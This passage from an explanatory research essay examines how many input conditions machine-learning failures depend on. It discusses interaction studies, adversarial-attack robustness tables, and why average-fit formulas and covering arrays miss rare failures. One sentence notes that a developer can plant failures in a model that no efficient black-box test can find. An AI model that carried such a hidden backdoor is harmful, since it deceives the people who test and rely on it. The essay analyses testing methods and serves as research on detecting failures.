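The pattern does not prove that some answers depend on nearly the whole input. If a network's formula had no terms with more than three patches, the joint effect of the eye and the beak would change in a straight line as more of the picture became visible. An effect that went from +1 with nothing else visible to −1 with everything visible would pass through zero halfway. Deng and colleagues averaged the size of the effects and ignored their sign, so terms of only three patches could produce strong effects at both ends and weak ones in the middle. The steep changes they found near the ends probably need groups larger than three, but not necessarily groups of 90.

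Their training experiments are better evidence that large combinations matter. They trained small networks on two tabular datasets, one from a census and one commercial, and rewarded or penalised interactions of particular orders. They then attacked each network by making many small changes to its inputs. The table shows how often the networks still answered correctly.

| Interactions the training favoured | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
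|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low order | 42% | 45% | 30% | 29% |
| No preference (ordinary training) | 38% | 39% | 27% | 26% |
| Middle order | 16% | 18% | 24% | 23% |
| High order | 7% | 2% | 22% | 21% |

Networks that relied on high-order joint effects were much easier to attack on the census data and slightly easier on the commercial data. This agrees with the earlier paper *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), in which Ren, Zhang and colleagues attacked standard image networks and compared the joint effects before and after. In ResNet-18, effects with less than half the picture visible fell only slightly, but with 95% visible the average effect dropped from 0.01 to −0.059.

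Some of that difference follows from the method. An attack changes the whole picture slightly, so hiding most patches hides most of the attack, and the measured effect can be large only when much of the picture is visible. The studies by Deng, Lou and Ren and their colleagues share a co-author, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

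Ren and colleagues tested the number of conditions more directly in another experiment. They took attacked pictures that ResNet-18 got wrong, replaced a random 30% of the pixels with the average of their neighbours, and found that the model then got 44% of the pictures right. If each failure had needed ten particular pixels, this would have disturbed at least one of them in 97% of the pictures. So most of these failures probably don't depend on a long list of particular pixels. More likely, the attack's effect is spread over the picture, and any large enough part of it is sufficient to cause the failure. The researchers had also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so the pictures were barely misclassified and a small disturbance could correct some of them.

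An FTFI number describes this kind of failure badly, because the failure occurs once enough small changes add up, and it hardly matters which ones. An attacker who can calculate the harmful direction for every pixel finds such failures easily, but a covering array would be a poor way to find them because its tests don't push every pixel in that direction at once.

### A close average fit can hide a rare failure

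The studies of language models show that a short formula fits the output well on average, but such a formula may not predict the failures. For example, a model with ten on/off features might answer correctly except when all ten are on. The simplest formula, "always correct", would match it on 1,023 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 99.9%. The one failure depends on all ten features, so a pairwise array would almost certainly miss it. If each feature is independently on half the time and the model answers a million questions a day, it would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

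Researchers usually measure fit by R², the share of variation in the output that a formula explains. R² can be very high even when the formula is wrong about the most important input. Suppose a text has 20 words and each word present adds 1 to the score, except that the score is −20 when all 20 are present. A formula that adds 1 for each word present has an R² of 0.9997. Among the more than one million versions of the text made by deleting words, it is wrong only about the complete text, which is the only version a user would send.

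Random hiding makes this worse for long texts. If each of 300 words has an even chance of being kept, a version contains about 150 of them and almost never more than 200. An average over such versions therefore depends on how the model handles fragments, not nearly complete reviews. Butler and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, in which they used their formula to choose the few words whose removal from the complete text would change the output most. Removing those words changed the output more than removing the words chosen by a formula without interactions. Lou and colleagues made a stricter check by comparing their formula with the model on every masked version, not just on average, but all the versions came from the same prompt, with words missing and none replaced.

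Intentional failures are harder still, because cryptographic theory allows a model's developer to plant failures that no efficient black-box test can find.

### Counting the conditions directly

The research so far measures average accuracy, joint effects or the fit of a formula. NIST counted FTFI numbers from bug reports, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for a learned model.

Some methods describe failures with rules whose conditions a researcher could count. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, a 2023 paper, presents a method that labels each test as a pass or a failure and learns rules of the form "if A and B, then fail". The number of conditions in a rule depends on the features the researcher supplies. For a system that manages network traffic, the researchers used sums of several traffic flows as features, so a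 rule with one condition could involve many inputs.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) uses decision trees to describe the failures of image networks. The method keeps the 20 most informative features and limits each tree to a depth of at most three. Each description therefore has at most three conditions, even if the failure depends on more. The short descriptions are not evidence that the failures need only a few inputs.

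Wan and Wang came closest to counting how many conditions a failure needs, by damaging pictures and the questions about them. When a model answered a question correctly under each kind of damage alone but not under both together, the failure needed exactly two conditions. They never applied more than one kind of damage to the picture and one to the question, so they could not have found a failure that needed three.

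A proper count would start from inputs that the model handles correctly and apply several distortions at once. For each failure, the researcher would remove the distortions one at a time, as in tracing the pump's failure, and count those needed for the failure. The same picture may also fail under a different set of distortions, so the researcher would need to try every order of removal and record the smallest number. For a language model that gives varying answers, each step would need many runs.

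*TestifAI* may already have produced the results needed for such a count. To check its predictions, it ran all 1,296 combinations of four distortions on every picture or question in its five tasks, which gave about 45 million results. If the individual answers were kept, each failure could be checked to see whether the same input also failed with one distortion fewer. This would show how many failures need one, two, three or four distortions, without any new runs.

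Four distortions are too few to test whether any failure needs more than six. Ten distortions, each either on or off, give 1,024 versions of each picture, so testing 1,000 pictures would take about a million runs. That is less than half the 2.16 million runs that one *TestifAI* task took with three distortions at six levels. Running every version would also reveal rare failures, which go unreported in bug databases. The result would apply only to that model and those ten distortions. Finding how many words in a prompt or features of a road scene it takes to trigger a failure would require separate experiments.
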